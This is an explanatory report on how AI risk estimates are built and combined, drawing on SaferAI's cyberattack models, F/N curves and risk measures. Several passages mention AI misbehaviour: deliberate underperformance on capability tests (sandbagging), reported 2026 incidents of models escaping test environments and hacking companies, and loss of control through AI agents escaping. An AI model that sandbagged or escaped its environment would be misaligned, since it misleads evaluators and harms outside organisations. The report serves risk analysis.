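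To draw a value, the computer needs a full probability distribution, whereas the expert has given only a best guess and a range. For quantities, the analysts fit a PERT distribution, a curve between a minimum a and a maximum b with its peak at the most likely value m. Its mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the number of attackers in the invented example is most likely 200 but could be anywhere from 100 to 600, the mean is 250. With the other factors unchanged, the baseline rises from $20 million to $25 million. An analyst who multiplied the most likely values would underestimate expected harm whenever the ranges extend further above those values than below them.

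The resulting distribution reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly harm, but not the variation from one year to the next. Ransomware might cause $20 million of damage a year on average but $200 million in a bad year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when rare, extreme events cause much of the harm, and recommend modeling those events separately.

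### Results for nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues estimate that in seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 cause more expected harm than attackers without AI. The increase is largest for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personal emails and gather information about victims. Estimated harm rises further, often considerably, with a hypothetical AI model that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

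The two exceptions are espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, where expected harm falls when attackers use AI. One reason, according to the simulated experts, is that AI tools would hinder or mislead highly skilled attackers. The fall is also partly an artifact of the method. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be between 5 and 60, which gives a mean of 17.5. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 12, but gives a narrow range of 8 to 16, which lowers the mean to 12. The mean falls even though the expert predicted an increase, because the top of the range dropped from 60 to 16. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in several scenarios, so the apparent fall in risk is weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

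In some scenarios the increase comes mainly from AI attracting more attackers, and in others from AI improving their chance of success or increasing the damage. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest cause. The simulated experts' reasons were that gangs lack the equipment for many more attacks and that frequent attacks draw the police. The attackers' skill also has no clear relationship to how much they gain from AI.

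The matched pairs of small and large targets give no clear sign that AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. For ransomware, AI increases the number of gangs and successful attacks against small companies, but has little effect on the number of gangs that attack large ones. For infrastructure sabotage, the most capable AI draws relatively more attackers toward large facilities, but successful attacks increase more at small ones.

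The ranges around all these estimates are wide and generally widen as AI becomes more capable. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes fall below the mean, so expected harm depends heavily on a minority of very high estimates. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

They don't add the nine contributions together, because the nine scenarios are only a sample of cyberattacks. A sum would also combine human experts' estimates for one scenario with simulated experts' estimates for the other eight, which might make small-company ransomware look like the dominant danger only because humans had estimated it.

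The individual estimates allow some tests against real-world data. Murray and colleagues report that one ransomware model predicts a substantial increase in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect security companies would notice it. If no such increase appeared, the estimates behind the prediction would need revision. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI abilities and criminal habits are both changing quickly.

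### When steps depend on one another

Multiplying probabilities is simple when steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. If two steps each succeed 10% of the time and are independent, both succeed 1% of the time. If they always succeed together, both succeed 10% of the time, and the scenario's contribution is ten times as large. The general rule covers both cases:

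P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The SaferAI method follows this rule by asking experts for the probability of each step, assuming the previous one succeeded. In principle, the product of these probabilities is correct even when the steps depend on one another. But the experts have to work out what earlier success implies, which is easy to underestimate.

Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 19% of the time, while the other half succeed only 1% of the time. Averaged over all gangs, the chance of success at each step is 10%. But nearly all the gangs that pass the first step are skilled, so their chance at the second is about 18%, and the chance of passing both is about 1.8%. An expert who pictured an average gang at every step would estimate 1%, which is too low by almost a factor of two, and the error would be larger for a longer attack.

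AI can create the same kind of dependence. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model's abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The SaferAI method accounts for some of this dependence because every estimate assumes a particular benchmark score. But two models with the same score can still differ in ways that affect several steps at once.

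The four main factors can also depend on one another, and the method does not correct for this. Murray and colleagues give the example that more people will probably attempt an attack if it succeeds more often. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, each with 5 attempts per attacker and $2 million of harm per success. In one, 200 attackers succeed 1% of the time and cause $20 million of harm. In the other, 400 attackers succeed 2% of the time and cause $80 million. Expected harm is the average, $50 million. Multiplying the average of each factor (300 attackers, 5 attempts, a 1.5% success rate and $2 million per success) gives only $45 million.

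Analysts could estimate these dependencies, but a model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise correlations, which means 10 for 5 factors and 45 for 10 factors. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and already requires 50 estimates from each expert, so adding the correlations could nearly double that number. Most people also find it much harder to judge a correlation than a probability. Jackson and colleagues conclude that assuming independence is rarely justified, but that the added estimates can be too uncertain to serve their purpose. They take this as a reason to use fewer factors.

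A reasonable compromise is to model only the strongest common causes. In the example with two kinds of gang, an analyst could calculate the contribution separately for skilled and unskilled gangs and add the two. The analyst would need to know the share of gangs that are skilled and each kind's success rate at every step, but no correlations. This method removes the error if the steps are independent within each kind.

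### Many narrow questions or one direct question

An analyst could avoid this multiplication by describing an AI system to the experts and asking how much damage it will cause per year. This takes much less work and isn't obviously less accurate.

Murray and colleagues prefer narrow questions because each is easier to think about and the answers show where the risk comes from. A hospital can't tell from a single figure of $90 million whether to spend its budget on training staff or on repairing software. Narrow questions also make it easier to locate disagreements. If two experts differ by a factor of ten, comparing their separate answers might show that they disagree only about the number of attackers.

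But Murray and colleagues concede that dividing an attack into detailed steps has drawbacks. A list of specific steps inevitably leaves out some routes that an expert would have considered when judging the attack as a whole. Experts who answer narrow questions might also each imagine a different method, so that their combined answers describe an attack that couldn't happen. For this reason, Murray and colleagues don't divide a step further when there is data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers do it.

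A more serious objection is that the formula leaves out how people react. If AI made the attack in the first example much more profitable, it might attract 600 attackers instead of 300, and expected harm would be $180 million. If companies responded by repairing their software faster and the success rate fell back to 1%, expected harm would be $60 million. Governments might also intervene if losses grew large enough. An expert who answers the direct question can consider these reactions, but one who estimates the chance of a single step against a fixed defense is never asked about them.

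Experts who agree on all four factors might still disagree about the total, because they don't believe it is the product of those factors. The analyst chose that formula, so the published range leaves out this disagreement.

The direct question also has a weakness: it leaves experts to do the modeling in their heads. One expert might picture a wave of small frauds and another a single attack on a bank, and neither they nor the analyst would know that they differed. Experts interpret even narrow questions differently, so the problem is probably worse for broad ones. Experts could account for how criminals and defenders would react, but they may not do it well.

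Narrow questions are better for deciding which step of an attack to defend, since a direct estimate contains no information about steps. For estimating the total, the direct question may be at least as good until the formula accounts for how attackers and defenders react. Asking both also provides a check. If the answers to the narrow questions multiply to $90 million and the experts' direct estimate is $30 million, the analyst should ask the experts why. They may expect defenses to improve, which the formula ignores, or they may have forgotten that AI increases the number of attempts.

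### Biological attacks and loss of control

By the end of 2025, Murray and colleagues had tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks, but they believe it also suits biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. SaferAI has since begun applying it to chemical and biological weapons, and is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

Cyberattacks are the easiest scenario to estimate because they happen constantly. Biological attacks are so rare that analysts can't calculate a success rate from past attempts, though Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline. There are also fewer experts in both biology and AI than in both computer security and AI. Some researchers have still made conditional estimates. Murray and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's estimate of how much more likely an epidemic caused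 by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science students able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points.

For loss of control, even the factors need new definitions, because there are no attackers to count. An analyst might instead use the number of AI agents in operation and the number of opportunities each has to escape. Both numbers could be very large, and the probability of a catastrophe per opportunity would be extremely small. With a billion opportunities a year, a probability of one in a trillion gives an average of one catastrophe per thousand years, while one in a billion gives an average of one per year. Analysts cannot currently distinguish between those two probabilities using benchmarks or expert judgment.

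## Which measures of risk can be added

An analyst can estimate the risk from each scenario as an average loss, the chance of an event or a bad-case figure, but only some of these measures give the right total when added. The following table compares five measures for two independent scenarios. Each scenario has a 4% chance per year of causing a loss of $100 million, and otherwise causes no loss.

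| Measure | Each scenario | Sum of the two | True value for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $4 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Average number of events per year | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Chance of at least one event in a year | 4% | 8% | 7.84% |
| 95th percentile of the yearly loss | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | $80 million | $160 million | $103 million |

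### Expected harm

Expected harms add exactly, even when the scenarios are correlated. In the five-scenario example, the hospital attack has a 5% chance of killing 20 people and the grid attack a 1% chance of killing 300. Let q be the chance that both happen in the same year. The hospital attack then happens alone with probability 0.05 − q, and the grid attack alone with probability 0.01 − q. If the two together kill 320 people, the expected number of deaths per year is

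20(0.05 − q) + 300(0.01 − q) + 320q = 1 + 3 = 4

The terms with q cancel, so the analyst doesn't need to know how often the attacks coincide. The total is 4 whether the attacks are independent (q = 0.05%) or every grid attack comes with a hospital attack (q = 1%). Multiplication within a scenario is more sensitive to dependence, because a correlation between the number of attackers and their success rate changes the product.

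q cancels only if the harms themselves add. If the two attacks together killed 400 people instead of 320, the total would be 4 + 80q, which depends on q.

Correlation also changes how the deaths are spread over time, even when it doesn't change the average. A year with 320 deaths happens once in 2,000 years if the attacks are independent, and once in 100 years if every grid attack comes with a hospital attack.

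### Frequencies and F/N curves

A frequency is an average number of events per year, so frequencies add for the same reason that expected harms do. If one kind of ransomware attack succeeds 36 times a year and another 14 times, the two together succeed 50 times a year.

Whole curves of frequencies add as well. Engineers call Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve an F/N curve when it shows, for each number of deaths n, the frequency F(n) of accidents that kill at least n people. For two systems, Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, add the curves point by point:

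F(n) = F₁(n) + F₂(n)

The area under an F/N curve is the expected number of deaths per year. An accident that kills 300 people counts once towards each value from F(1) to F(300), so adding up all the values of F counts it 300 times. In the five-scenario example, the values from F(1) to F(300) add up to about 5 and the values beyond F(300) to about 15, which gives the same total of 20 as before. Readers can't see this on most published curves because engineers usually draw both axes on logarithmic scales, which distort the area.

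Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned such curves from accident records. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* covers 1967 to 2001 and compares rail accidents with those on the roads and in the air. It also separates out the train accidents that Automatic Train Protection, a system that brakes trains automatically, could have prevented. Because the curves add, an analyst can subtract the preventable accidents from the total to find the remaining risk. AI analysts have few accident records, but they could do the same with estimates, by subtracting the scenarios that a proposed safeguard would stop.

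An F/N curve counts each accident separately, so two attacks that each kill 20 people in the same year count as two accidents with 20 deaths each, not as one with 40.

### The chance of at least one event

The probabilities in the five-scenario example add up to 7.00%. If the scenarios are independent, the true chance that at least one of them happens in a given year is

1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99999 × 0.99999 = 6.89%

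The sum is slightly too high because it counts a year with two events twice. For two events, the correction is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With more events, the analyst adds the probabilities of the individual events, subtracts the probability that both events in each pair occur, adds back the probability that all the events in each group of three occur, and continues with alternating signs. This is the inclusion-exclusion principle. In the example, the pairs subtract 0.11 percentage points and the groups of three add back only 0.0005, so the pairs account for nearly all of the correction.

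However the five scenarios are related, the chance that at least one occurs is no higher than the sum of their probabilities, 7.00%, and no lower than the largest single probability, which is 5% for the hospital attack. If a regulator accepted a chance of 8%, the sum alone would show that the listed scenarios meet the limit.

The approximation fails when events are likely. Ten independent scenarios with a 30% chance each sum to 300%, but the true chance of at least one is 97%. Murray and colleagues' method estimates both the expected impact and the yearly probability of at least one successful incident. Even when calculated correctly, this probability is of little use for a common crime. In the earlier cyberattack example, AI raised the number of successful attacks from 10 to 36 a year, but the chance of at least one was above 99.99% in both cases.

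Independence can also fail inside a scenario, when two routes share a step. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of entering a network through phishing and a 40% chance of entering through a software flaw, then a 50% chance of running malware once inside. Each complete route succeeds 20% of the time, and treating the two as independent gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. But both routes depend on the same malware step. The attacker has a 64% chance of getting in by at least one route, and then a 50% chance of running the malware, so the overall chance of success is 32%. Murray and colleagues avoid the error by calculating the shared step separately.

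### Percentiles

The 95th percentile of a yearly loss is the amount that losses don't exceed in 95 years out of 100. In the table at the start of this section, each scenario causes no loss in 96% of years, so its 95th percentile is zero. The chance that neither causes a loss in a given year is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so the chance of at least one loss is 7.84%. This is more than 5%, so the 95th percentile of the total loss is $100 million, whereas adding the two scenarios' percentiles gives zero.

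The sum can also be too high. If each scenario had a 6% chance of the loss, each would have a 95th percentile of $100 million, and the two percentiles would add up to $200 million. Both losses would occur together in only 0.36% of years, so the 95th percentile of the total would still be $100 million. The sum of percentiles is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the percentile of the total.

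Banks know this measure as value at risk. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a good measure of risk should meet, and called a measure "coherent" if it meets all of them. One is subadditivity, which requires that the risk of two things together is at most the sum of their separate risks:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

The other three are simpler. Doubling every loss should double the risk, and adding a certain loss of $1 million should raise the risk by $1 million. A position that always loses at least as much as another should have at least as much risk. Value at risk meets these three but can violate subadditivity, as the example shows, so a bank could keep every department within its limit and still exceed the limit for the whole bank.

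*Raising Value at Risk* (Wirch, 1999) discusses a remedy based on the average of the losses beyond the percentile. The last row of the table uses a measure of this type, the average loss in the worst 5% of years. For one scenario, those years consist of the 4% with a loss of $100 million and another 1% with no loss, so the average is $80 million. For both scenarios together, the average is about $103 million, well under the $160 million obtained by adding the two separate averages. Adding these averages gives a safe but loose upper bound on the combined figure.

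Expected harm meets all four conditions, and for subadditivity the two sides are always equal. It also depends on the size of the worst losses, whereas a percentile may not. In the five-scenario example, the 95th percentile of yearly deaths is 20, and it would still be 20 if the pandemic killed a billion people instead of a million.

Percentiles make concrete statements about AI risk possible, but they can't be added across scenarios. Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". To make such a claim about nine scenarios together, an analyst has to go back to the simulations behind them, add up the losses draw by draw, and read the percentile off the combined results. Best guesses don't add either. The most likely number of deaths in each of the five scenarios is zero, so adding these guesses gives zero.

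### How errors pass into the total

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are known exactly. In practice every contribution is an estimate, and the uncertainty of the total depends on whether the errors in these estimates are related.

Suppose nine scenarios each have an estimated contribution of $100 million a year, with a 90% range from $50 million to $150 million, for a total of $900 million. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, they partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. The range of the total then grows with the square root of the number of scenarios, so it extends $50 million × √9 = $150 million on either side, from $750 million to $1,050 million. An analyst can add the ends of the ranges only if all the errors move together, which gives a range from $450 million to $1,350 million.

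If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the half-width of the range for n scenarios is

50 × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If the scenarios' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the total of the nine scenarios ranges from about $565 million to $1,235 million, or 37% either way. Modeling 900 scenarios instead of nine would narrow this only to 35%, whereas with independent errors it would narrow the range from 17% to under 2%. Adding scenarios improves coverage but does little to reduce an error they all share.

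The most important error shared by the scenarios in an AI risk model is probably in the estimate of what the AI model can do. Murray and colleagues assume that tests measure its abilities correctly. But tests can underestimate an ability if the testers don't try hard enough to draw it out, or if the AI model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would reveal a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk in every scenario, which would affect the result more than any other parameter.

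If there is a 20% chance that the tests missed an ability that triples the contribution of all nine scenarios, the expected total is 0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 2,700 = $1,260 million, and the chance that the total exceeds $2 billion is 20%. If each scenario instead had its own independent 20% chance of tripling, the expected total would be the same, but the total would exceed $2 billion only if at least six of the nine tripled, which has a 0.3% chance. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would therefore calculate the correct expected total but underestimate the chance of exceeding $2 billion by a factor of more than 60.

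The SaferAI models can already handle this. In Murray and colleagues' diagrams, the factors that AI affects depend on a benchmark score, which the analyst can enter as a range instead of a single value. To combine nine scenarios, the analyst would draw one score from the range, use it in all nine, add up the results, and repeat with another score. Drawing a separate score for each scenario would let the errors cancel when they shouldn't.

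The experts are another shared source of error. Eight of the nine SaferAI scenarios rely on simulated experts from one AI model, and if that model's estimates tend to be too low, all eight contributions are too low. Human experts can also be overconfident. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect from people who know they are outliers. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some hardly adjusted their ranges. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect dependencies between probabilities, so their totals may look more certain than they are.

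### Deaths, dollars and disruption

An analyst can add contributions to risk only if they are measured in the same unit. The SaferAI models measure economic damage in US dollars, which suits ransomware, but a model of biological attacks would more naturally count deaths. Koessler and colleagues see a common unit as a major advantage of thinking in terms of risk, because a company can then compare cyber risks with biological ones and divide its safety budget consistently.

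The simplest solution is to keep two totals, one for deaths and one for dollars. Each is a valid sum, but together they may not be enough to rank the options. Suppose one scenario contributes 3 expected deaths and $5 million of damage a year, and another contributes 0.5 deaths and $40 million. Which is worse depends on the value the analyst places on preventing a death. At $2 million per death, the first scenario contributes $11 million and the second $41 million. At $20 million per death, the first contributes $65 million and the second $50 million. The two scenarios are equally bad at $14 million per death, and the first is worse at any higher value.

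Governments already use such values when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. HSE commissioned research on whether the value should depend on how people die. In one study, reported in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), 78 people in focus groups compared small increases in the risk of different fatal accidents. They clearly dreaded some deaths, including murder, drowning and train accidents, more than others. But people also worry less about causes that rarely kill, and this largely offset the dread. The researchers recommended the same value for every cause they studied, £1.38 million per prevented death in 2004 prices.

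A second study in the same program asked people to judge as citizens instead of thinking of their own safety. They gave priority to preventing the deaths of people under 40, deaths after long suffering, and deaths for which someone else was to blame. Neither set of answers is wrong, but they imply different relative weights for deaths, and so different totals. The analyst should at least state which weights the total uses.

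Other harms have no accepted unit. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but warn against neglecting discrimination, disinformation and societal disruption just because they still lack metrics. Until those metrics exist, a total measured in deaths counts a week-long blackout that kills nobody as zero. Some philosophers doubt that every harm can be put on one scale even in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists this problem, called incommensurability, among four major challenges to expected utility theory, the view that a rational person maximizes the average value of the outcomes.

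Scores are a common way to compare different kinds of risk. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one chart with categories of likelihood and impact. But an analyst can't add the scores. If an impact score of 3 meant 100 to 1,000 deaths and a score of 4 meant 1,000 to 10,000, two events with a score of 3 would together kill 200 to 2,000 people, so their combined score would be 3 or 4, not 6.

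### When one rare scenario dominates

In the five-scenario example, total deaths have a mean of 20 a year and a standard deviation of about 3,500, roughly 175 times the mean. Nearly all of this variation comes from the pandemic and loss-of-control scenarios.

An even rarer scenario could dominate the total. Suppose the analyst adds a sixth scenario with a 1 in 100 million chance per year of killing all 8 billion people. It adds 80 expected deaths a year, raising the total from 20 to 100. A safeguard that stopped every hospital and grid attack would now lower the total by only 4%, although it would prevent almost all the attacks that are likely to happen. If the true chance were 1 in a billion, which no expert could rule out, the new scenario would add 8 expected deaths a year instead of 80.

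The problem gets worse if the analyst also counts the people who would never be born, because the harm then has no obvious upper limit. A large enough figure can decide the result at any probability above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists unbounded value among its four challenges.

Leaving out the sixth entry would hide a risk that many people care about more than all the others. It is better to publish both totals, 100 with the entry and 20 without it, along with the F/N curve.

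### Stricter limits on large accidents

Expected harm treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as equal to 1,000 accidents with one death each. Many people think the large accident is worse and that limits should reflect this. Koessler and colleagues find that when regulators set limits on deaths, they more often specify several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected value.

One way to do this is to draw a line on the F/N diagram and require the curve to stay below it. Evans and Høj give the usual form of the line as

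C(n) = L / n^α

where L is the accepted frequency of accidents with at least one death. With α = 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people have to be ten times as rare. With α = 2, they have to be a hundred times as rare, so the limit is much stricter on large accidents.

The main argument for such limits is that a large accident does damage that a death count leaves out. A country can replace a few doctors every year, but an epidemic that kills a third of a city's doctors in a month leaves other patients without care. Society can also learn from small accidents and correct its mistakes, but it may not be able to do so after a catastrophe.

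Measures of individual risk alone can miss this. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) distinguishes individual risk, the yearly probability that one person dies, from societal risk, the probability of an event with many deaths. If the 20 expected deaths in the original example were spread evenly over the world's population, each person's risk would be 1 in 400 million a year, which seems negligible even though the same system has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of killing at least half a million people.

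Public attitudes give these limits some support. In a review for the same HSE program, the economist Michael Spackman argued that the scale of accidents may matter to people as citizens, even if it matters less when they think about their own safety. For example, a passenger thinking about their own safety has little reason to care whether a fatal crash kills one person or a hundred, but might care about the difference as a voter.

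Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that these lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. The result depends only on the point where a system's curve comes closest to the line or crosses it furthest. With L = 1 and α = 1, a system that has 0.011 accidents a year, each killing 100 people, crosses the line and fails with 1.1 expected deaths a year. Another system could stay just under the line at every size up to 1,000 deaths and pass, even though it would cause about 7.5 expected deaths a year.

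The inconsistency appears when two systems are combined. In Evans and Høj's example, one system has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and another has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Each just reaches the limit C(n) = 1/n, so each is exactly tolerable. Under a consistent rule, the two together should also be exactly tolerable when their limits are added to give 2/n. But the combined frequency of accidents with at least 10 deaths is 0.11, which is only 55% of the limit of 0.2 at n = 10. If two AI companies in this position merged, they could add 0.09 accidents a year with 10 deaths each and still meet the combined limit, although expected deaths would rise from 2 to 2.9 a year.

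Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility instead, meaning the average harm after weighting each accident by how bad it is. An analyst can still build in aversion to large accidents, for instance by replacing n deaths with n^1.2, so that an accident with ten times as many deaths counts about 16 times as much. The contributions still add exactly, because each is a frequency multiplied by a fixed number. With this weighting, the pandemic and the loss of control would make up 94% of the total in the five-scenario example, instead of 75%.

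Choosing the exponent is a value judgment, and regulators disagree widely about how strict to be. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the accepted frequency of accidents with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Aversion to large accidents can also increase the expected number of deaths. If the same money could prevent either one expected death from a pandemic or three from hospital attacks, a rule that prioritizes pandemic prevention leads to two more deaths on average, and its supporters have to explain what society gains in return.

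Weighted harm is the more consistent choice for adding up AI risks, but it gives even more influence to the two probabilities that analysts know least about. An F/N line has the practical advantage of testing accidents of each size separately. If the pandemic estimate were ten times too high, a weighted total would be wrong by a factor of more than six, but the line would still show correctly whether there were too many hospital attacks.

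## When scenarios affect one another

Adding up separate scenarios gives the wrong total if two events do more harm together than apart. The total can also be wrong if one event makes another more likely, if a single cause sets off several scenarios, or if attackers and defenders change their behavior.

### Two events that make each other worse

The plain sum assumes that the hospital and grid attacks together kill 20 + 300 = 320 people. But if the neighboring hospitals have no power either, they can't take in the patients. Suppose the two attacks together kill 2,000 people. If q is again the yearly chance that they coincide, the total needs an extra term:

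q × (2,000 − 20 − 300) = 1,680q

If the attacks are independent, q is at most 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the extra term is at most 0.84 expected deaths a year. An analyst could ignore an error of that size in a total of 20. The true figure is probably lower, because two unrelated attacks in the same year would usually be months apart.

But the attacks might not be independent. A hostile state could launch both at once because the combination kills more people. If half of all grid attacks came with a hospital attack, q would be 0.005, the extra term would be 8.4, and the total would rise from 20 to 28.4. The two attacks can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens at all, so q is at most 0.01 and the total is at most 36.8.

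Two events can also do less harm together than the sum of the harm each would do alone. If the grid attack had already forced the hospital to move its patients elsewhere, an attack on its computers might kill nobody.

### Listing the combinations

The analyst can restore the sum by treating each combination as its own scenario. With q = 0.005, the two attacks become three entries that never overlap:

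| Entry | Probability per year | Deaths if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack alone | 0.045 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Grid attack alone | 0.005 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Both together | 0.005 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Total for the two attacks | | | 12.4 |

The other three scenarios still contribute 16, so the total is again 28.4, this time without an interaction term. The same approach works for any number of scenarios:

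R = Σₛ P(s) × h(s)

Here s runs over every possible combination, P(s) is the chance that exactly those scenarios happen, and h(s) is the harm they do together.

The drawback is the number of entries. Five scenarios have 31 possible combinations: 5 single scenarios, 10 pairs, 10 groups of three, 5 groups of four and one group of all five. Twenty scenarios have 1,048,575, far more than any group of experts could estimate.

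The analyst needs to include only a few combinations if the rest can't add much to the total, and can often check this without knowing how the scenarios are correlated. Suppose a hospital attack during the engineered pandemic would kill 100,000 more people than the two events would kill separately. Even if every pandemic came with a hospital attack, the combination would add only 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1 expected death a year. If the two were independent, it would add 0.05. The analyst can leave this pair out of a rough estimate. The combination of hospital and grid attacks could add as many as 16.8 expected deaths a year, so it needs its own entry.

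Larger groups of scenarios usually matter less than pairs. If three independent events each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, all three will happen in the same year once in a million years on average. An analyst with 20 scenarios could therefore check the 190 pairs and ignore most of the larger groups. This shortcut fails when one cause can set off many scenarios at once, because large groups may then be almost as likely as pairs.

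### One event that triggers another

A grid attack might make a loss of control more likely, for example by cutting power to the systems that operators use to monitor AI agents. Suppose the chance of a loss of control is 1 in 100,000 in a year without a grid attack and 1 in 1,000 in a year with one. The overall chance is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00002

This is twice the original figure, so the scenario's contribution rises from 5 to about 10 and the total from 20 to about 25.

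The sum still works here if the harms add, and the analyst would have found the correct total by entering 0.00002. But an expert asked about loss of control probably pictures an ordinary year in which the power stays on. The analyst can avoid this error by asking for the probability in years with and without a grid attack, then averaging the answers as above.

Some triggered events are easy to leave off the list. Chin distinguishes the first-order effects of AI from second-order effects, which people discuss less often. For instance, automation might cause mass unemployment, which might cause political instability. An analyst who counted only the direct effects of unemployment would miss the harm from the instability.

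Triggered events can also trigger further events. If each event sets off r others on average, and r is less than 1, a single initial event leads to

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

events in total. This is 1.25 events if r is 0.2, 2 if r is 0.5, and 10 if r is 0.9. If the analyst counts only the initial events, the total is too low by the same factor, assuming that all events do equal harm. The analyst would also need a very accurate estimate of r when it is close to 1, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

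Chin links such cascades to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another are inherently prone to catastrophe, because small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. This can happen even when each part seems to work as intended. Chin gives the example of a highly optimized global supply chain, where a minor disruption could spread until the whole system collapsed.

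### One cause behind several scenarios

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Meta said its incident happened because Irregular, a company that tests AI models, made a mistake when setting up the test environment, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reports that a testing partner's mistake also caused Google's incident. Irregular itself described the breaches involving models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as a single issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

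An analyst might have listed such a breach at each of the four companies as a separate scenario. Suppose each had a 2% chance per year. If the four were independent, all of them would happen in the same year about once in 6 million years. If they could happen only through a mistake by the same testing company, all four would happen together once in 50 years. The expected number of companies affected is 0.08 a year in both cases, so a sum that counts companies doesn't show whether the breaches are linked. The link matters if four breaches at once do more than four times the harm of one, for instance because there are too few specialists to respond to them all.

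Nuclear engineers often represent shared causes with a "beta factor", the fraction of failures that affect every component at once. If even a tenth of the breaches in the example had a shared cause, the chance of all four happening in one year would be at least 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500, which is much higher than if the breaches were independent.

When the analyst can identify the cause, it can go into the model directly. Suppose there is a 1% chance per year that criminals steal an AI model that is very good at finding flaws in widely used software. In a year when this happens, the chance of a hospital attack is 90% and the chance of a grid attack is 50%. In other years they are about 4.1% and 0.5%, so the overall chances are still 5% and 1%. If the two attacks are otherwise independent, the chance of both in one year is

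0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.041 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0047

This is more than nine times the 0.0005 the analyst would get by assuming independence. If the attacks coincide in all these years and kill 2,000 people each time, the extra harm is about 7.9 expected deaths a year.

The shared cause also changes which safeguards look worthwhile. Preventing the theft would make each attack rarer, which would reduce expected deaths by about 1.7 a year in the plain sum. But it would also make the combination much rarer, so the true reduction would be about 9.2. A company that relied on the plain sum might reject a security measure worth more than five times its apparent value.

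### Attackers and defenders who adapt

A risk model usually uses fixed probabilities, but people learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects phishing emails. If an attacker's first 100 emails fail, the attacker can use those failures to write a better 101st. An analyst who treats each attempt as an independent repetition of the same event will underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in.

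With a fixed 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance per attempt rises steadily from 1% on the first attempt to 3% on the last, the chance of at least one success is 87%. Defenders learn too, and could lower the chance per attempt instead.

Adaptation can also link otherwise unrelated scenarios. Suppose criminals cause $40 million of damage a year through phishing and $50 million through software flaws. If neither scenario affected the other, a perfect defense against phishing would reduce the total from $90 million to $50 million. But if half the phishing gangs switched to software flaws and did as much damage as before, the total would fall only to $70 million.

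If people react to the total itself, the analyst has to find a level of harm that is consistent with the reactions it causes. In the earlier example of a cyberattack with AI, expected harm was $90 million a year before anyone reacted. Suppose that for every $10 million of expected harm, companies improve their security enough to lower the success rate by 5% of its original value. Expected harm H, in millions of dollars, is then

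H = 90 × (1 − 0.005H)

which gives about $62 million. If instead every $10 million of harm attracted 5% more attempts, the minus sign would become a plus and H would be about $164 million.

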